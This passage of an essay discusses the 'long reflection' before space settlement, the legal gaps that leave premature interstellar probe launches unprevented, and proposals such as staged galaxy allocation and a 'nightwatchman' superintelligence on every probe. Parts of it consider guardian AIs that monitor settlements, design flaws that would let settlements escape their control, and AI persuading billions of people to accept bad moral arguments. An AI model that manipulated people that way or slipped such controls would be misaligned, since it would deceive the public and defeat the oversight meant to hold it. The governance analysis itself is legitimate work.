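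Stocker also doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". The reader who proposed the example of the regretted probes shares this worry and concludes that society should inch forward, see what happens and deliberate again, starting with changes that almost everybody accepts, such as ending poverty. Society would keep changing during such a reflection, as MacAskill also expected. In an interview quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, he imagines a society with vastly more intelligence and technological power than ours that holds back mainly from moving to the stars. Hanson's objection largely does not apply to this narrower restraint, but the more people changed everything else, the more likely they would be to slide into something irreversible without noticing.

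Dai and Ord disagree less than their titles suggest. Ord replied to Dai that he sees correcting human flaws as part of the long reflection. He pictures the reflection as a continuation of the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that has already improved morality over thousands of years, and he is wary of formalising it in case it gets stuck. Dai answered that Ord's phases may be in the wrong order. Until people have corrected most of their flaws, they could arrive at bad values or stop reflecting too early out of collective overconfidence, so humanity would not be secure when the reflection began. If Dai is right, the value of waiting depends far more on the quality of the process than on its length, and a poor process might do no better than the hasty group.

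Careful thought might lead everyone to the same conclusions, wherever they start. Humanity would then lose little by launching hastily, provided that the probes could still take new instructions or that their passengers could change their minds. If the probes had a fixed goal, this agreement would not reduce the loss.

There are good reasons to doubt such convergence. The reader who raised the regretted probes argues that slightly different versions of the same reflection could end in vehement disagreement, because what people learn first frames what they learn later. Someone who read world history before Western philosophy might reach different conclusions from someone who read them in the opposite order. In that case $q_1$ has no single value, since each party would rate the others' considered futures below its own. The group could then fairly object that the collective reflection would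 have reached conclusions the group hated.

But collective reflection would still allow a bargain, which no group could reach by itself. MacAskill points out that when one actor decides everything, the world loses the gains from trade between moral views. Suppose one side wants as many happy people as possible and doesn't care where they live, and another wants to keep the Milky Way wild. Both could get nearly everything they want if the first side settled other galaxies and left this one alone. A group that launched first would have no reason to ask what the others wanted, and could easily destroy something that mattered a great deal to them but hardly at all to the group itself.

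### Reflection at machine speed

Advanced AI might do ten thousand years' worth of thinking in ten. The shorter delay would save almost no galaxies, because so few would be lost in the full ten thousand years. But it would be safer. At one chance in 87,000 a year, the risk of natural extinction over ten years is about 0.01 per cent, and people would have much less time to become attached to a static world.

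Ten years would still be long enough for somebody to launch. In the earlier example of ten independent groups, the chance of a launch reached 50% after seven years. Fast reflection makes waiting easier, but it does not remove the conflict with a group that refuses to wait.

Some parts of reflection are also hard to speed up. Billions of people would have to understand and accept the conclusions, and most would do so only as fast as ordinary conversation, politics and generational change allow. If AI systems did most of the thinking instead, the range of ideas might narrow. The reader who doubted convergence suspects that society has made moral progress because many people with different blind spots could correct one another, and worries that a few prolific AI systems with similar habits of thought would dominate the discussion. Dai's fear about manipulation applies here too, because an AI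 that could explain a moral argument to ten billion people could also persuade them to accept a bad one.

A sensible compromise would let AI do the parts of the deliberation that anyone can check, such as working out the consequences of each proposal or finding bargains between people with opposing views, and leave the judgements to people. This might take decades or centuries instead of ten years. Even a thousand-year delay would put only one galaxy in five million out of reach, so there is no need to choose the fastest method.

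### When a launch takes only part

Humanity would not necessarily lose everything by launching early. In the earlier example, a fleet travelling at 99 per cent of light speed had a million years' start on one travelling at 99.9 per cent, but kept only about two thousand bright galaxies. Even if whoever launched the slower fleet made those galaxies worthless, humanity would lose only about one part in two million of what it could have had, and would have had a million years to think about the rest.

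The others would have to stay calm, however. If the first launch frightened them into launching at once, with values 10 per cent worse than those they would have reached, humanity would lose about 200,000 times as much from their reaction as from the first launch itself. When later probes can be faster, the best response to a premature launch is usually to keep deliberating.

If the first group's probes were as fast as any could ever be, and the group had sent enough of them to fill each galaxy within a couple of thousand years, the others would have to act much sooner. They could keep deliberating after the launch, but they would also want time to build their own fleet, so they might have only a few centuries to decide.

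Even a small launch could make some conclusions impossible to carry out. If humanity decided after long thought that other galaxies should be left as they are, or that no one should ever again create beings that suffer terribly, a single settled galaxy might break the rule. A partial launch would do less harm to goals that call for more of something, because most of it could still be obtained. The Milky Way is also a special case. It is only one of billions of galaxies in the calculation, but it is the one an early launcher is most likely to take, and everyone who exists lives in it.

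### The people nobody asked

The comparison so far counts only outcomes, but humanity would also lose its say in the decision. This would be true even if the group's values turned out to be exactly the ones humanity would have reached. If someone sold the family house at a fair price while the relatives were away, the relatives would lose no money, but most people would still think they had a complaint. Much more is at stake with the universe than with a house, and humanity could not get it back.

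A defender of the group might reply that the relatives lived in the house, whereas almost nobody alive will be affected by what happens a billion light years away. They might add that the universe belongs to no one yet. John Locke argued that people may take from what is held in common if they leave enough, and as good, for others. If humanity divided Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally among about eight billion people, each person would get about 2.5. A sect with a million members would be entitled to about 2.5 million galaxies, far more than the two thousand it might hold after a partial launch.

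This defence works for some launches. A sect that took a few thousand distant galaxies, treated the inhabitants well and left everyone else free to do as they liked would have done the others little wrong. The defence fails for a group that aims at every galaxy within reach, because the others get nothing, and it is doubtful for one that takes the Milky Way. It also depends on equal division being the right rule. Humanity might have preferred to share the galaxies in some other way, hold them in common or leave most of them alone, and a launch prevents it from making that choice even when the group takes less than an equal share.

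The future inhabitants of those galaxies have the most at stake, and nobody can ask them what they want. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Gottlieb calls settling space a "different people-different number choice", meaning that it changes both who will exist and how many. If humanity had waited, different people would have lived there, so a settler with a good life cannot say that the hasty launch made things worse for her. The clearest victims would therefore be settlers whose lives are so bad that they would have been better off never existing.

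The people alive at the time of the launch could claim that the group should at least have asked them, and this claim is harder to dismiss because so little is lost by waiting. Lack of time can excuse a group for not consulting others, as it excuses a doctor treating an unconscious patient. But launching ten thousand years early gains only one more galaxy for every 500,000, which is a poor excuse for ignoring everyone else. A group that honestly believed humanity was about to destroy itself would have a better excuse, since soon there might be nobody left to ask. But it could act on that fear by sending a few probes programmed to stay dormant for as long as they kept receiving signals from home.

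## How an early launch might be prevented, and what prevention costs

Hardly anyone could recall a probe after launch, so people who want time for collective reflection have to prevent the launch itself. International law gives them few ways to do so.

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined. Cassandra Steer (2026), in *Why current space race could turn fatal if we don't agree on new rules*, compares it to a constitution. It sets out lasting principles and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements. States find those agreements much harder to reach.

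Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars the "national appropriation" of outer space by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A replicator that took asteroids apart and surrounded a star with collectors would come close to occupation. But lawyers disagree about whether the article binds companies and individuals as well as states, and a 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract from an asteroid. The launch itself would also not be a claim, since the occupation would begin only when the probe arrived, perhaps a billion years after the state that allowed the launch had ceased to exist.

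Governments are already testing the limits of the article. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for work on the Moon, allow "safety zones" around a country's activities. Hindustan Times' *Artemis II* (2026) reports that Steer regards this as an attempt to "carve out a loophole". On 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that Americans have the right to settle the solar system under US law, and promised to carry faith, freedom and individual liberty into an interplanetary civilisation. The proclamation creates no programmes and gives no orders to federal agencies, according to Dinner's *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026), but it is an unusually open statement of the idea that whoever leads in space should bring their own values.

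Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to preventing a premature launch. It makes each state responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise those activities. No government could continuously supervise a probe that took two centuries to answer its first message. But the article lists nothing that a state must refuse to authorise, and each state decides for itself. In November 2026, for example, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites to house AI data centres, over objections from astronomers and rival operators. Common Dreams' *The Orbital Enclosure*, a fiercely hostile opinion piece, complains that one country's regulator gave away something that belongs to everybody. That regulator, or any other country's, could in principle license a probe.

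Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies and to consult others before an activity that might interfere with their work in space. Space agencies apply the contamination rule mainly by cleaning spacecraft bound for places like Mars, so that microbes from Earth don't confuse the search for life there. A machine that turned an asteroid belt into copies of itself would be a far worse contaminant, but the treaty does not define "harmful". The consultation rule would not cover interference in the Andromeda galaxy, because no state has any work there. Even when a state must consult others, they cannot veto its plans.

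Past practice also suggests that the Outer Space Treaty wouldn't prohibit a launch. The United States has sent five spacecraft on paths out of the solar system, including the two Voyagers, and no state treated this as a breach. None of the five can copy itself, but the treaty doesn't mention copying. A state could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

### Agreeing on rules before anyone can launch

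States could fill the gap by promising not to license any self-replicating probe that would leave the solar system until an international body approved it. Article VI already obliges them to license their companies, so they would only have to agree on one ground for refusal. The United States is designing a suitable procedure. According to K&L Gates' *Race For Space Superiority* (2026), the US Office of Space Commerce has proposed a single process for authorising novel space activities. States would give up almost nothing by promising this today, because nobody can build such a probe, and the promise would not affect scientific craft that only fly past other stars.

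80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile by a charity that gives career advice, makes the general case for acting early. It recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property in space, settle disputes over it and restrict weapons, and suggests that falling launch costs make this an unusually influential time. It also acknowledges that how this work would lead to results is less clear than in other fields. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* gives a reason to start with the solar system. A country or company that seized its unowned resources could gain perhaps a billion times as much energy and turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one. Rules about the Sun and the asteroids would therefore also determine who could launch.

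Rules made now might not survive the arrival of very advanced AI, because a power that suddenly had a billionfold advantage might ignore them. Work on them could still be useful if it shaped what the leading space powers wanted, or gave them practice at cooperating. Progress has been slow. The United Nations has set up a working group to recommend, by 2028, ways of preventing an arms race in space, which Monocle's *Is it a bird?* describes as "diplomacy but not disarmament".

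Stone goes further and argues for a ban on interstellar travel until humanity understands the dangers that could destroy a galaxy and has worked out how to govern a galaxy. These dangers include vacuum decay and, more speculatively, faster-than-light travel, which would let an attacker arrive without warning. Settlements around different stars would soon diverge, and each would be another place where someone might cause such a disaster. In Stone's view, spreading out protects humanity from an asteroid but makes these dangers worse.

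This case is strongest while nobody can build a probe, since the ban then gives up nothing. Waiting looks less clearly right once somebody can. The ban then has to hold against everyone who wants to break it, and the careful may fear that the careless will leave first. If $h$ is the chance each year that someone evades the ban, the chance that it holds for $T$ years is

$$(1-h)^T\approx e^{-hT}.$$

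For a ban to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, its annual chance of failure, $h$, would have to be below about one in 95,000, compared with one in 950 for a century. A ban is therefore much more plausible as a way to protect a short period of reflection, perhaps one sped up by AI, than a long one. Stone's condition for lifting the ban might also never be met, since no experiment could prove that nobody will ever find a way to trigger vacuum decay.

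### Giving everyone a share first

Some of the pressure to break a ban comes from the rule that whoever arrives first owns what they find. If everyone already had a secure share of the galaxies, nobody would gain much by arriving first. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, takes this approach. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to avoid a race, and in the story they delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space governance covers what happens afterwards.

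*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical essay, describes a plan to give people claims to resources in space, which they could sell, possibly after a waiting period. The plan's designers also consider releasing the resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on.

Staged release suits collective reflection well. If each gap between releases were ten times the last, seven tenths of the galaxies would still have no owner after a 10,000-year reflection. The last tenth would be released after ten billion years. By then, about 80 per cent of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach, on Ord's figures. The designers could avoid that loss by shortening the last few gaps.

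The critic objects to letting people sell their shares, because those who were rich before advanced AI arrived could buy up other people's galaxies. In Russia in the 1990s, a few buyers did the same with the vouchers for shares in state companies that the government had given citizens. The critic would either forbid sales or allocate only the nearest thousand light years now and let later generations decide about each shell beyond. Both changes would keep more of the future open. The critic also thinks that a permanent division based on today's wealth would encourage people to grab as much as possible beforehand, including by fighting safety measures that slowed them down. The critic concedes that the supplement's designers see a similar danger in dividing the future according to bargaining power.

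The plan would also set universal rights. According to a comment on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the plan's designers admit that it might take an advanced AI to define torture and slavery exactly. Whoever enforced the rights would need those definitions before the first settlers left.

*On Owning Galaxies* objects to any scheme for dividing galaxies among owners. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only as long as someone powerful enough enforces them. A superintelligence that did not already care about them would have no reason to respect them. A division could still be useful, but someone would have to enforce it. If a group took someone else's galaxy, the owner might not find out for millions of years and could probably do nothing about it.

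### A guardian on every probe

The supplement briefly suggests an answer, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligence whose only job was to enforce a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people.

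Forethought first argues that it would be difficult to punish anyone at such distances. Neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to hear of a crime and respond, and each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave others to spend their resources on a war. Even if every settlement were safe from conquest, a single rogue one could waste resources in a race to claim more, set off a disaster that spread at the speed of light, or create suffering on an enormous scale. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so if only one star system in a billion ever did such a thing, there would still be about a hundred of them.

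This argument assumes that settlements differ from one another. If one group filled the universe with copies of a single AI and corrected every error, they hardly would. The guardian is for people who want many free societies, and it would work like this:

1. Before any launch, humanity designs the guardian and agrees on its rules. Forethought accepts that this might delay settlement. It might even be wise to wait until technology has almost stopped advancing, because only then would the designers know which dangers to guard against.
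2. When the probe lands, the guardian keeps enough power to win any conflict inside the settlement. It watches heavy industry, and it makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or cannot interfere with it.
3. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and blocks launches that break agreed limits on racing.
4. It stops anyone from seizing others' property, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. For this, the guardian or a trusted delegate has to check how people use their computers and other resources.
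5. It can enforce contracts if both sides want it to. Suppose a man on Earth promises to create blissful minds for a friend in Andromeda, who promises to run copies of him in return. Without an inspector on the spot, the man could go on paying a cheat for more than two million years before he found out.
6. It changes its rules when a legitimate authority tells it to, for instance after a vote by everyone, or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

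Forethought is less sure about letting the guardian collect taxes to pay for shared projects such as defence against aliens.

The sixth step is difficult because, on the earlier figures, only about a fifth of the galaxies that a probe could reach at 99 per cent of light speed are near enough for a reply to get back to Earth. Settlers in the rest could receive new rules from Earth but could never vote on them. Unless each region had its own authority, the people living near the centre would eventually be the only ones deciding for everyone.

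Forethought raises several objections itself, including that the first launch with a guardian is a lock-in event. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while rogues would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought replies that alternatives such as a wave of machines that turns everything into pleasure, or a wise AI that makes all the important decisions, would lock in even more. That seems right, but these are all ways of settling the universe, and leaving the galaxies empty for a few thousand years would lock in less than any of them.

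Another objection is that identical guardians would share any flaw. Forethought considers using different designs, but notes that this raises the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets a settlement escape control. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every settlement can escape. With ten designs spread evenly, total failure is practically impossible, but there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least a tenth of the settlements can escape. Using ten designs would be better if rogue settlements could harm only themselves and their own subjects, but the risk would be nearly ten times as high if any one of them could trigger vacuum decay.

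The guardians would also have to watch people closely for a very long time. Forethought expects they might need to monitor every large industrial facility, which some people would see as the end of privacy and self-government even if the guardians interfered with nothing else. To limit this, the guardians could switch themselves off once settlers had filled every reachable system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. Most lives might come after that point. But Ord expects the Local Group to become isolated only in about 150 billion years, so the monitoring would last more than ten times the present age of the universe. Switching the guardians off would also leave nobody to prevent suffering.

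Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guardian would enforce only the narrow rules. It thinks people will eventually be able to build AI systems with a provably limited remit, but nobody can guarantee this for any AI today.

The rule about carrying a guardian works only if somebody can stop groups from leaving the solar system without one. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a treaty between the United States and China centred on a night-watchman superintelligence, which would prevent war, violations of people's rights, and premature claims to space while everyone negotiated what should come next. The proposal assumes that developers have already learned to build AI that both sides can trust. It also needs an acceptable fallback in case the negotiations fail. On Earth, the fallback could be that each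 side keeps what it already owns. But nobody owns the galaxies, and a country that expected to win a race for them would want a better offer than one that expected to lose.

### Getting there first

Armstrong and Sandberg think the best way for a dominant group to stop others from leaving is to get to their destinations first, using the "police probes" mentioned earlier. They suggest that, with a good enough system of backups, the probes could stay in place indefinitely. A guardian travels with the settlers, but a police probe is there before they arrive, so it can deal with fugitives who would never agree to carry a guardian.

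But sending a police fleet is itself an early launch. If everyone's probes can fly equally fast, the authorities have to leave before the first fugitive does, so the safest date for them is the earliest possible one, when humanity has deliberated least. They also have to cover every galaxy, because a fugitive needs only one. By the earlier theoretical estimates, sending antimatter probes to all 4.13 billion galaxies would take the whole output of a Dyson swarm for 2.3 hours. An authority with a thousandth of the swarm could collect the energy in about three months, but one with a billionth would need about 260,000 years. Only somebody who already controls much of the Sun's power could therefore send a police fleet, and they would have better ways to prevent a launch.

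The mildest kind of police fleet would only stop others from building, and would obey whatever humanity eventually decided. Launching it would lock in far less than most launches, but it would still settle who gives the orders and what counts as building without permission. Rivals could not distinguish it from a conquest, so they would have good reason to send their own probes at once. A police fleet makes sense only if nearly everyone agrees to it, and people who could agree on that could probably agree to stop one another from launching.

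### Stopping a launch at home

The authorities would have the advantage inside the solar system, because everything is close and a fast launch needs equipment that is hard to hide. The table shows what it would take to launch a 30-gram replicator with fusion brakes from a coilgun, using the same assumptions as before.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Launch energy | Roughly the same as | Length of coilgun | Time to nearest star |
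|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10¹¹ J | A large wind turbine's output in a day | 4,600 km | 420 years |
| 10% | 9 × 10¹³ J | A large power station's output in a day | 460,000 km | 42 years |
| 50% | 6 × 10¹⁷ J | 8 hours of the world's energy use | 14 million km | 8 years |
| 80% | 1.6 × 10²¹ J | Nearly 3 years of the world's energy use | 61 million km | 5 years |

For the two faster launches, monitors could limit how much energy anyone stored and inspect anything that looked like a very long gun or a very large laser, neither of which a small group could hide for long. But if 30-gram replicators are possible, along with fusion engines small enough to stop them at their destination, nobody could detect a slower launch by tracking energy, because one turbine could supply enough in a day. The gun would still be thousands of kilometres long, but a laser might replace it.

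Slow probes leave time to respond, however. In 10,000 years, a probe at 1 per cent of light speed travels 100 light years, and roughly 17,000 stars lie within that distance. The authorities could send a fast police probe to each of those stars, and it would arrive long before most slow probes could. The police probes would have to cover only a tiny part of one galaxy instead of the whole reachable universe. Probes at 10 per cent of light speed could reach up to a thousand times as many stars in that time, so monitors would do better to catch them before they leave the solar system.

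How intrusive the monitoring must be depends on the replicator's mass. If it weighs 500 tons, monitors need to watch only a few very large industrial projects, much as nuclear inspectors watch enrichment plants. If it weighs 30 grams, they have to look for the replicator itself, because one hidden on an asteroid could build the power station and the gun. They would have to inspect cargo for undeclared items, and perhaps inspect every laboratory able to make such a device. This would be closer to controlling biological weapons, where the dangerous material is small and the same equipment has ordinary uses.

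Monitors would also have to notice gradual changes, such as the stealthy build-up that Stone describes in *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*. Each step could look like ordinary business, so it would be easier to enforce a limit on total collecting area than to judge what each collector was for. Limiting each owner to a billionth of the swarm would not stop anyone from launching a light probe, because even the fastest launch in the table would take only about three and a half hours of an owner's whole output. But the owner would still need a very conspicuous launcher.

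### Who would hold the power

An organisation able to stop everyone else from launching would be in the best position to launch. In the earlier example, 100 independent groups with a 1 per cent chance each had a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one launch. An authority that stopped them all but had a 10 per cent chance of launching for its own purposes would make an early launch much less likely. If it did launch, however, it would also control the solar system, and nobody could overtake or overrule it.

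Today the United States is the obvious candidate to enforce a launch ban because of its lead in launch capacity, which Parrack and Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026). A US ban on dangerous launches, backed by US forces, would look much the same to China whether or not it was meant to protect humanity's choice. The enforcers could also classify a rival's mine as a disguised launcher, or use cargo inspections to steal industrial secrets. Forethought thinks nobody should trust any present government with the nightwatchman's powers, because a government can turn tools for catching terrorists on its political opponents.

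Several powers could share control instead. Suppose five of them vote on each launch, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad one and a 90 per cent chance of approving a good one. If a majority is enough, they approve a bad launch about 0.9 per cent of the time and a good one 99 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, they almost never approve a bad launch, but they approve a good one only 59 per cent of the time, and one stubborn member could prolong the wait for ever, which is Hanson's fear about the long reflection. A majority rule looks better if the five judge independently and three of them can't divide the universe among themselves and shut out the other two.

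The powers could also do without a central authority. In *AI 2040*, countries deliberately make their AI hardware vulnerable, so that each can destroy the others' if the agreement breaks down. Launchers are already vulnerable. A gun millions of kilometres long is an easy target, and so is a laser array that must stay synchronized to within a fraction of a wavelength. If each power could see and destroy the others' launchers, no power would need to govern the others. This arrangement suits a world with a few strong powers but would fail if thousands of groups could launch. It would also be dangerous, because someone might mistake an ordinary freight launcher for the start of an attempt to break the agreement and start a war.

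Some precautions would limit the damage an enforcer could do, whoever it is. The body that stops launches should own no launchers or replicators. It should learn as little as possible, such as whether an energy store is above the limit but not how the owner uses it. Its powers should expire unless others renew them, and the equipment itself should enforce this. A law requiring an all-powerful agency to dissolve itself would do little, but interceptors that need a new code from several countries every year would stop working if the agency tried to keep them without those countries' consent.

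An expiry date for the ban itself creates a different problem, because everyone would prepare to launch on the day it ended, with the fastest probes and whatever values they then had. Lifting the ban in stages would weaken this incentive. The authorities could first open a few thousand galaxies to settlers, with guardians that prevented further launches, so that people could find out whether the guardians worked and the rules were bearable before risking the rest. But news from even the nearest large galaxy would take millions of years to arrive, so the first trials would have to be around nearby stars, from which results would arrive within decades.
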